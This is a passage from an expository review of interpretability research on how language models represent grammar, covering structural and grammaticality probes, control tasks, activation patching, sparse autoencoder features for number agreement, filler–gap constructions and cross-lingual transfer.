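The program accepts the first five pairs and then stops. The tree wrongly links "rusted" to "cabinets" instead of "key", but the other four links are right. The probe therefore scores 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. Researchers call this the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) because it ignores which word depends on which and what kind of link it is. For comparison, linking each word to the next would get two of the five links right.

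In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate structural probe for each layer of each model, using nearly 40,000 newspaper sentences. Syntax trees were usually easiest to recover from layers in the first half of the model. Probes recovered poor trees from most layers of a three-billion-parameter version of T5, but even there the probe on the best layer recovered more than 70 per cent of the links between words.

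### What the probe learns by itself

A high probe score doesn't show that the hidden states contain grammar, because they may only identify each word while the probe learns the grammar from its labelled examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to tag "walk" as a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

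In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their first real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random, fixed tag, so "key" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A model can't learn these pairings in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them.

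The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018. The larger probes have a hidden layer between input and output, which lets them learn more complicated rules than a linear probe can.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

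The probe with 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on real tags, only a tenth of a point above the linear probe, and it also learned most of the random tags. Its score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo's hidden states encode.

The results for dependency links were less reassuring. The control rule attached every occurrence of a given word to the same arbitrarily chosen target, which was the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer learned these arbitrary links slightly better than the real ones (93.0 against 92.3 per cent). A simpler probe without a hidden layer scored 89.0 per cent on real links and 82.4 per cent on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6 percentage points.

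Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe predicted real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word easier to identify.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same random tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise a word list, while the real task also requires context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can account for success on random tags. Its prompt-based probe scored 74 per cent on them and so looked unselective, although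 other tests had suggested the opposite. Hidden states carry information about which word is present, which helps with any task defined word by word.

A low selectivity score is thus hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still recommends control tasks as a baseline, but it treats low selectivity as leaving open whether the hidden states contain the property.

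### Long links and distracting nouns

An average score over ordinary text can also hide the sentences on which a probe fails. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for these failures in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the older masked model BERT-large. They used nearly 12,000 sentences from the web to train structural probes and an extended version, the polar probe, which also recovers the direction and type of each link. They then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones built to vary one feature at a time.

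The distance between two linked words in a sentence had the largest effect on the probes' accuracy. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. When the verb was three words from its subject, the probes' accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, since most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words.

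Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, such as those inside several nested clauses. At a depth of ten in ordinary sentences, the trained probes did only about as well as untransformed hidden states. But the distance between two linked words could matter more than their depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes recovered the innermost link ("fox" to "protects") more often than the outer ones because its two words are adjacent.

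Nouns between the subject and the verb caused the polar probe to make errors even in simple sentences. With a single intervening phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe produced more wrong trees than right ones, often linking the verb to the nearer noun as well as to its real subject. These errors were somewhat less common with BERT, which processes the words on both sides of each word. Errors were also more common when the verb had the wrong form.

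These errors may come from the probe rather than the model. The polar probe did worse when the two nouns matched in number, but Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a matching noun made models more confident about the verb form. If a matching noun helps the model choose a verb but makes the probe's tree worse, the model probably doesn't rely on that tree alone to choose the verb.

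Word predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy in ordinary sentences. In the artificial ones, its effects were small and inconsistent: accuracy rose slightly when one word in a link was less predictable and fell when the other was. The probes therefore weren't just tracking how expected each word was. They should work fairly well on a sentence like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2021 that syntactic probes generalise poorly to sentences made of invented words.

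Despite these failures, the probes recovered far more links than either untransformed hidden states or a guess based on word distance, so some tree structure is readable from all three models. Probe scores are less reliable for comparing two wordings. "Sadly, the key rusted" and "The key, sadly, rusted" mean the same thing, but the second puts the subject farther from the verb, so a lower probe score on it would not show that the model represents it less well.

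### Tree scores and grammatical choices

If the syntax tree that can be read from a model's hidden states reflects how well the model handles grammar, models with more accurate trees should make better grammatical choices. Agarwal and colleagues tested this prediction on 32 models with 14 million to eight billion parameters, from families including GPT-2, Llama and RoBERTa.

BLiMP tests a model's grammatical choices with English minimal pairs. A program generated the pairs from templates, in 67 sets of 1,000 that cover 13 grammatical phenomena. One pair contrasts "The cats licked themselves" with "The cats licked itself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. For masked models, researchers use a similar score, computed by masking each word in turn. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is less reliable. As Hu and colleagues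 point out, a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" couldn't answer, however much grammar it had learned.

Agarwal and colleagues used three syntax probes: the structural probe, a close variant that rotates the hidden states and rescales each dimension, and a head-word probe that identifies the word each word depends on. They also trained a control probe, because generally better hidden states could improve both tree scores and BLiMP accuracy even if the two had no direct connection. The control probe estimated how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They compared only words with the same part of speech, which kept most grammatical information out of this task.

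The table shows how well each probe's score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences predicted a model's overall accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variation in accuracy between models the probe's score explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the score explains none of it.

| Probe | Coefficient | p-value | Adjusted R² |
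|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

With a coefficient of 0.133, a model whose tree score is ten points higher would be expected to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the syntax probes had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The control probe had a significant relationship for one choice of layers, even though it did not measure sentence structure.

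Results for individual phenomena were similar. After correction for the number of tests, tree scores were significantly related to accuracy only for agreement between a pronoun and its noun, as in the example with the cats, and only with the structural probe and its variant. But the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", so a single significant result may be due to chance. For agreement between subject and verb, where a correct tree seems most useful, the coefficients for all three syntax probes were slightly negative.

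### How much 32 models can show

The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a relationship. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's coefficient, and a correlation with accuracy of about 0.28. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time, and the correction for testing 13 phenomena makes the test of each one even less sensitive.

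Many of the models are also closely related. Four are sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and four of T5, and models in the same family share much of their design and training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Nearly all the models did similarly well on BLiMP, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the accuracies varied too little for the head-word scores to predict them, which would be a problem even for a useful measure.

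The study provides good evidence against a very strong relationship between tree scores and accuracy. Even at the upper end of the interval, tree scores would explain only about a third of the variation in accuracy. A tree score therefore can't replace a direct test of grammar, at least for models of this size and type.

Agarwal and colleagues also made comparisons within each model, which depend less on the number of models tested. They chose four difficult BLiMP sets and identified the link between words that seemed most relevant to each choice. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the link is between "prints" and "aggravate". They then checked whether the probe recovered the link in the same sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

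This match rate must be corrected for chance, as agreement between answers is. If a probe recovers the link in half the sentences, it will match an unrelated set of outcomes 50 per cent of the time, however often the model is right. A match rate of 40 to 60 per cent therefore suggests little or no connection when the success rate of either the probe or the model is near 50 per cent. But two of the four sets put a distracting noun before the verb, where Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes make errors. In some mismatches, the model may have handled the subject correctly and the probe failed to detect it.

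Across all 67 sets, Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's tree scores for the pairs it got right with its scores for the pairs it got wrong. Only eight sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right. The test is weak where models rarely fail, since 99 per cent accuracy on a set leaves only ten failures to compare. Sentences from one template also tend to have similar trees, which makes differences harder to detect. Still, many of the sets produce plenty of failures, and a strong connection between tree scores and correct answers should have shown up in more of them.

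### A probe trained on corrupted sentences

Wang and colleagues had more success with a probe that predicts whether a whole sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and, where possible, corrupted a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Shuffling turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?". Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 94 per cent of a sample of the corrupted sentences as unacceptable.

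The probe was linear and used only the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop. Wang and colleagues chose the best layer using held-out artificial sentences like those the probe was trained on, then tested it on established benchmarks without further training. Memorisation is a less likely explanation here than in an ordinary probing study, because the benchmarks contain subtler errors than the training data.

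The probe was compared with string probability, measured as the average log probability per token so that long sentences weren't penalised for their length. For minimal pairs, the measure was the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher. For unpaired sentences, it was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. CoLA contains about 10,700 single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and SyntaxGym is a smaller test of particular constructions. Ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

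| Model | Score used | BLiMP pairs | BLiMP (AUC) | CoLA (AUC) | SyntaxGym (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | String probability | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | String probability | 0.78 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.61–0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B | String probability | 0.79–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.52–0.56 |
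| OLMo-3-7B | Probe | 0.80–0.81 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.55–0.60 |

String probability did much worse when sentences were not paired, as the account by Hu and colleagues predicts, because differences in message no longer cancel out. The probe's scores also fell, though by less, so its output probably depends on more than grammar.

String probability did better than the probe on some kinds of English error. On pairs testing agreement between pronouns and nouns, string probability was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time in all six models studied, and the probe 90 to 98 per cent. On pairs testing ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that readers can fill in, string probability was right 82 to 89 per cent of the time and the probe 71 to 78 per cent.

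A probe trained on damaged text might have learned to detect anything odd. To check this, Wang and colleagues used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one describes a likely event, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than string probability at identifying the likely sentence. Its scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability (0.23 to 0.47 on BLiMP and CoLA). Both results suggest that the probe responds more to sentence form than to general oddness.

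Traces of grammaticality seem to be spread widely across a model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues found that a probe restricted to about ten of the numbers in those states still worked well if they chose the numbers carefully. Small random selections also gave useful results.

### Transfer to other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied the probe, trained only on English, to six other languages. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of the four models they tested this way. All figures are AUC except in the two rows for minimal pairs.

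| Test | Llama-3.2-1B, string probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, string probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, minimal pairs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
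| Chinese, minimal pairs | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The gains were clear in the larger model but often tiny in the smaller one. The main exception was the Dutch minimal pairs, where string probability did better than the probe in all four models. String probability works best on minimal pairs, but the probe did better on the Chinese ones.

Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly in Llama-3.2-1B, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English may dominate the model's internal representations because it dominates the training text. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the English probe was trained on a large set of corrupted sentences, whereas the others were trained on the benchmarks in their own languages, most of which were much smaller.

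The introduction to this study probably states one comparison backwards. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox for the claim that GPT-2 gives a long, correct sentence about a rusted key 146 trillion times more probability than "The key to the cabinets are on the table". But they use the figure to show that models don't always give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities, so the ungrammatical sentence should be the more probable one. The sentences' lengths also suggest an error. The correct sentence has nine more words, and an average probability of about 1 in 37 for each would make it 146 trillion times less probable. None of the experiments depends on this figure.

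### How both results can hold

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntactic probing fails to predict grammatical performance, while Wang and colleagues conclude that models encode grammaticality in their hidden states. The conclusions differ partly because Agarwal and colleagues' main test compared models, while Wang and colleagues compared sentences within a model. Two models could have equally good BLiMP scores even if a linear probe recovers syntax trees more easily from one than from the other. A different probe might still separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in both models.

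That can't be the full explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model and found little. The probes also measured different things. A tree score shows how well a probe can recover the structure of an acceptable sentence, and Agarwal and colleagues never applied their probes to the unacceptable sentence in each pair. The grammaticality probe was trained to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. A model's hidden states could indicate that a sentence is faulty without encoding a complete tree in a form that a linear probe can recover.

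The two groups also tested their probes against different outcomes. Wang and colleagues tested whether their probe agreed with the benchmark's labels, so it could succeed on a sentence where string probability failed. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their probe predicted the model's own choice, which is based on string probability. A probe can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Wang and colleagues' probe might do so, since it correlated only weakly with string probability.

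The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, researchers could read grammatical information from hidden states, but that information was only loosely related to the probabilities the model gave to sentences. Neither study changed the hidden states to see whether the probabilities changed, so the information could still affect a model's output in ways these comparisons would not detect.

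## Which grammatical representations affect a model's output

Researchers test whether a model uses the grammatical information that probes can detect by changing its internal activations while it processes a sentence and checking whether its next-token probabilities change. Most of this work concerns small grammatical choices, such as "is" or "are" after a subject, because the right answer is easy to define.

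### Swapping one activation

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. For example, "The man in the park" should continue with "is", and "The men in the park" with "are". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

A researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the plural one. The model then processes "The man in the park" again, but a program replaces one activation, such as the output of a particular layer at the word "man", with the one saved from "men". The later layers compute as usual from the replaced activation. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen.

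| Run | Probability of "is" | Probability of "are" | Odds of "is" against "are" | Natural log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man in the park" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.3 |
| "The men in the park" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| "The man in the park" with one activation from "men" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

The log odds of the two original prompts are 4.6 apart, and the swap moved them by 2.3, or half of that distance:

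effect = (patched log odds − original log odds) / (other prompt's log odds − original log odds)

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the noun itself. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses this kind of fraction, averaged over many sentence pairs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) reports the shift itself, which would be 2.3 in this example.

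A large effect shows that the activation influences the choice between these two verb forms in these sentences, but not that it represents grammatical number in general. "Is" and "are" often introduce forms such as "is walking", so an activation that seems to control number may partly control the choice of tense. To reduce this problem, Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the model's preference across 367 pairs of verb forms and gave more weight to the verbs the model was likely to produce.

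Replacing the whole vector for "man" before the first layer in effect gives the model the other prompt, so the verb is bound to change. Researchers learn more from a swap limited to one component or one part of a vector. A swap with no effect is hard to interpret, because another part of the model may carry the same information.

### Splitting an activation into features

The activation for "men" carries more than plural number. It may also indicate that the word is a noun and refers to people. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these properties by rewriting the activation as a short list of features from a large learned dictionary. In a common version, the equations are:

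z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ, k)

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢvᵢ

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The matrix Wₑ and the vector bₑ turn h into a much longer list of numbers, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining number zᵢ is the strength of one feature, and vᵢ is the direction that feature contributes to the reconstruction. The vector b is the same for every activation. Training adjusts Wₑ, bₑ, b and the vectors vᵢ to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

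Without the limit on active features, the autoencoder could use one feature for each number in h and reproduce the activation perfectly without separating anything. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty, added to the error, that grows with the total strength of the active features.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and 70 million parameters. Its activations contain 512 numbers, and their largest dictionaries contain 32,768 features, of which 32 can be active at once. To change the strength of a single feature from zᵢ to a new value zᵢ′, a program replaces the activation h with

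h′ = h + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)vᵢ

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers work out what each one corresponds to from the text that activates it and the effects of changing it.

### Plural features and default singulars

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features that control number agreement in English. They kept features whose strengths hardly overlapped between singular and plural prompts, then swapped each feature's strength between paired prompts and measured the effect on the verb. They repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

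The table shows the feature with the largest effect in each model. In all three models, this feature was stronger on plural nouns than on singular ones. "Lowering" means setting the feature's strength on a plural noun to its strength on the singular counterpart, and "raising" means the reverse. The figures are fractions of the full difference between singular and plural prompts.

| Model | Sentence and the noun that the next verb agrees with | Lowering the plural feature | Raising it |
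|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The **men** in the park …" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | "The **men** that the dog sees …" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | "The man that the **dogs** …" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The **men** in the park …" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The **men** that the dog sees …" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The man that the **dogs** …" | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "The **men** in the park …" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
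| Llama-3.1-8B | "The **men** that the dog sees …" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "The man that the **dogs** …" | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Changing one feature greatly shifted the preference between singular and plural verbs in all three models. Nearly all of the features with a substantial effect marked plural nouns. Singular-marking features appeared only in Pythia's longest test sentences and, in one case, in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models treat the singular as a default and mark only the plural. In Pythia, a feature that favours singular verbs was active by default, and plural nouns changed the verb mainly by suppressing that feature.

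The autoencoder itself may be partly responsible for this pattern. Because only a few of its features can be active at once, it can describe a two-way distinction economically by marking one value and leaving the other unmarked, however the model encodes the distinction. The interventions on Pythia and Gemma give some independent support for the pattern, since removing the plural signal worked better than adding it. In Llama, however, adding the main plural feature worked better than removing it for every type of sentence.

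In Pythia, eight embedding features had substantial effects in sentences like "The men that the dog sees". Their individual effects add up to 3.6 times the full singular–plural difference, so they can't be separate contributions. Some also vary with subject matter, with one strongest on words for people and organisations, another on words for objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words to do with art, religion and communication. The larger models had fewer relevant features, and the same feature had the largest effect in all three types of sentence.

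### Features that can change a verb but normally don't

Some features in Pythia that were active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb in the model's output when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them. A probe could still use these features to detect plural nouns.

It is harder to spot the opposite problem, where adding a feature can change the verb even though the model doesn't use that feature for agreement with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in the fifth of Pythia's six layers. Adding this feature at the end of prompts like "The men that the dog sees" strongly favoured plural verbs. But without the intervention, the feature's strength there depended on whether the noun inside the relative clause ("dog") was singular or plural, not on whether the main subject was. They therefore began to check that a feature's strength also differs between singular and plural prompts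 without intervention.

They also traced a known weakness in subject-verb agreement to a particular feature. In "The boys that the mother …", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular. When the main subject is plural, Pythia copies a feature that favours plural verbs onto every token of the relative clause. This later helps the model choose a verb for "boys", but it interferes with the verb for "mother". Removing the feature from the last token raised the preference for singular verbs and eliminated much of the interference.

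The interference was worse when the main subject was plural and the nearer noun singular than the other way round, which fits with the model marking plurals more strongly. People show a similar asymmetry. The experiment shows that the model uses a representation, and also identifies a misplaced signal that makes a grammatical error more likely. However, it tested verb forms in a very small model, not answers to questions.

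### Questions, relative clauses and displaced phrases

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" stands for the person the teacher liked, although it comes before "the teacher". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end after "liked", but it can't continue with "her". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence can continue with "her", as in "The man knows that the teacher liked her", but it can't end after "liked". Researchers can therefore patch activations between the two versions and compare the probabilities the model gives to a full stop and "her".

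English has many filler–gap constructions, and linguists have long argued that they share an underlying structure. In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models treat them alike, in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in a model's activations and swaps only the part of the activation along that direction:

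patched activation = b + ((s · a) − (b · a))a

Here b is the activation from the original prompt, s is the activation from the other prompt, and a is the learned direction, with length 1. Training chooses a so that the swap makes the model produce the other prompt's continuation. If a direction learned from some constructions also works on one left out of training, the constructions probably share part of a mechanism. The study found such sharing. Directions learned from common constructions transferred better to others, and rare constructions were more often the ones transferred to.

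Kumon and Yanaka object that a trained direction can overfit to particular words. In the 2025 study, some of the words used to score the model appeared in both training and test sentences. Similar hidden states could also come from different attention heads. They therefore used ordinary activation patching, which needs no training, and tested attention heads and other components separately. Their sentences covered seven constructions:

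| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | The man knows who the teacher liked. |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | The boy wondered who the doctor admired. |
| Direct question | Then, who did the girl choose? |
| Relative clause | The customer who the lady sounded like … |
| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the dancer is listening to is … |
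| Topicalisation | Actually, the kid the guest hated. |

In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads mattered in all seven, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero). Early layers process the filler, these heads carry information from it to the verb, and later layers turn that information into a prediction. Sentences that required the model to name a capital city's country showed a different pattern, so the heads don't simply carry any useful information over that distance. The same heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions.

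Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also had a mechanism shared between the constructions, although the heads were in different layers. The shared structure here doesn't depend on a trained direction, so the objection to the 2025 study's method doesn't overturn its main conclusion.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads in Pythia 1B by up to 1.5. This raised accuracy on most BLiMP minimal pairs that involve fillers and gaps, except where the model was already close to perfect. Accuracy also rose noticeably for several other phenomena, including quantifiers, deeply nested clauses and the forms of pronouns. For subject–verb agreement, accuracy improved only on sentences where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads may help the model track grammatical structure more generally, not only link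 fillers to gaps.

### A mechanism that constructions don't share

The words "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, which are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student has liked any" can begin an acceptable sentence, but "The student has liked any" can't. Conditionals, questions, superlatives and the word "only" also allow these words. Some linguists have proposed a single semantic rule for all these contexts, and a 2021 probing study of an older type of language model suggested that the model had learned such a rule.

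Kumon and Yanaka tested eight of these contexts in Pythia 1B. For each pair of prompts, they compared the probability of "any" or "ever" between the two prompts, before and after patching. Comparing "any" with "some" in a single prompt would have been less useful, because "some" is often acceptable in both prompts.

The important components differed between contexts. With "no", for example, information reached the end of the prompt in earlier layers than in some other constructions. Conditionals and superlatives depended most on different components. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine grammar with the meaning of the word that permits "any", and does so differently in each context.

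Two sentence patterns that linguists group together may thus depend on different parts of a model. One could then fail while the other works, but the experiment compared sentences with different meanings rather than rewordings of the same sentence. It also doesn't show that the model answered wrongly in any of the contexts.

### Grammar shared between languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B across 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model's middle layer, and trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. For each language and property, they then identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the probe.

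For some properties, the lists from different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent. One feature appeared in the lists for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different properties also shared about 14 per cent of their features on average. The overlap was larger for pairs that languages often express in a single word ending, such as masculine and singular (41 per cent).

When Brinkmann and colleagues deleted every feature listed for at least two languages, probe accuracy for Llama fell to 61 per cent on average. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64 per cent. The probes therefore depend on these features, but the results don't show whether the model uses them to write. Brinkmann and colleagues selected the features with a gradient-based approximation, which estimates the effect of a very small change. Solinsky and Pakhomov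 found that such estimates can miss features that have a large effect when actually changed.

A translation experiment gave more direct evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature for number, gender or tense in Llama-3-8B while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. (They omitted gender for Turkish, which doesn't mark it.) The change often altered that property in the translation and rarely affected the others. The same feature had this effect in several languages.

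For these interventions, the researchers had to set features to values well above those in ordinary text, and they tuned the values for each property and language. Some attempts failed or produced nonsense. The experiment shows that a shared feature *can* control grammar in several languages, but it is therefore weaker evidence that the model normally uses the feature this way. Some features that strongly affected a probe did not have a similar effect on the model's own text.

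Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used distributed alignment search to test transfer between languages. They studied four models with between one and about three and a half billion parameters, and 15 languages from English and Bulgarian to Farsi and Korean. Each of their three constructions covered at least seven languages:

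| Construction | English example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man / men near the cabinet" | "is" or "are" |
| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | "he" or "she" |
| Filler–gap question | "I know that / what she saw" | "the" or a full stop |

Researchers learned a direction in one language and applied it in another. This changed the output more than in the controls for all three constructions in all four models. One control applied the direction to an unrelated construction. Another kept the context but scored arbitrary continuations, such as "dog" against "run" after "The man" or "The men".

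This method is open to Kumon and Yanaka's objection about overfitting. Boguraev and colleagues responded with a further test using grammatical continuations absent from training, and the effects mostly remained larger than in the controls. They couldn't run this test for pronoun gender because not every language had suitable alternative words.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar at every sentence position analysed, and grammatical similarity explained the pattern better than shared language family did. Languages that resembled many of the others tended to transfer well in both directions. In mGPT, how well a language transferred was only weakly related to its amount of training text for number agreement and filler–gap questions, but the correlation was 0.72 for pronoun gender. All of these correlations are uncertain because each comparison included between seven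 and 13 languages.

The results suggest that a model can reuse part of a grammatical mechanism even when every word in the sentence is different. But a shared direction may not be the whole mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues point out that Arabic has a separate grammatical form for exactly two things. Their method might show poorer transfer from English to Arabic without revealing how a model represents this extra category.

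### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Changing a feature can leave a model's output unaffected even when the feature has a convincing label. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, showed this in very small models trained on artificial languages, including a simple fragment of English. Their autoencoders had features for each part of speech, including one active only on adjectives. They set this feature to values ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model generated sentences, but neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed.

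Another feature seemed to track how much of an arithmetic expression was still missing. It was active when exactly one more part was needed, but changing it did not affect how many parts the model added. Menon and colleagues argue that training should reward autoencoders for finding features that affect output, and a method along these lines often found such features in their artificial languages.

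These were two-layer models, so the results are weak evidence of how common inert features are in larger ones. In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov found both inert plural features and ones that changed the verb. The objection therefore applies to any claim that depends on a feature's label alone, but not to claims based on its measured effect on the output.

Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder's features reflect what the language model has learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders captured about as much of the variation in an untrained Pythia-70M, whose output is meaningless, as in the trained model. Boguraev and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found apparently interpretable features in untrained models. Such features can therefore come from patterns in the text or from the autoencoder's own training.

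Another objection, which Boguraev and colleagues give as one reason for preferring another method, is that different training runs produce different dictionaries from the same model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a related problem, the differences between families of autoencoders trained in different ways. They used features that respond to a single word and its variants, because deleting one has a clear expected result, a drop in the model's score for that word.

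It did fall significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested across different combinations of model and autoencoder. Cho and colleagues report that the effect of the deletion depended on the autoencoder family, even when the underlying model was the same. With one family, LlamaScope, the word's rank among possible next tokens returned to within a factor of two of its original value in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, while with others the damage lasted. The study didn't examine grammar or repeated runs of the same training method, but it shows that a feature's apparent importance can depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder.

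A defender of these methods can reply that if changing the activation in a certain direction turns "are" into "is", that remains true of the language model even if a second autoencoder learns different features. But claims about how many plural features a model has, or whether it has a singular one, do depend on the autoencoder. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split single properties into several nearly identical features.

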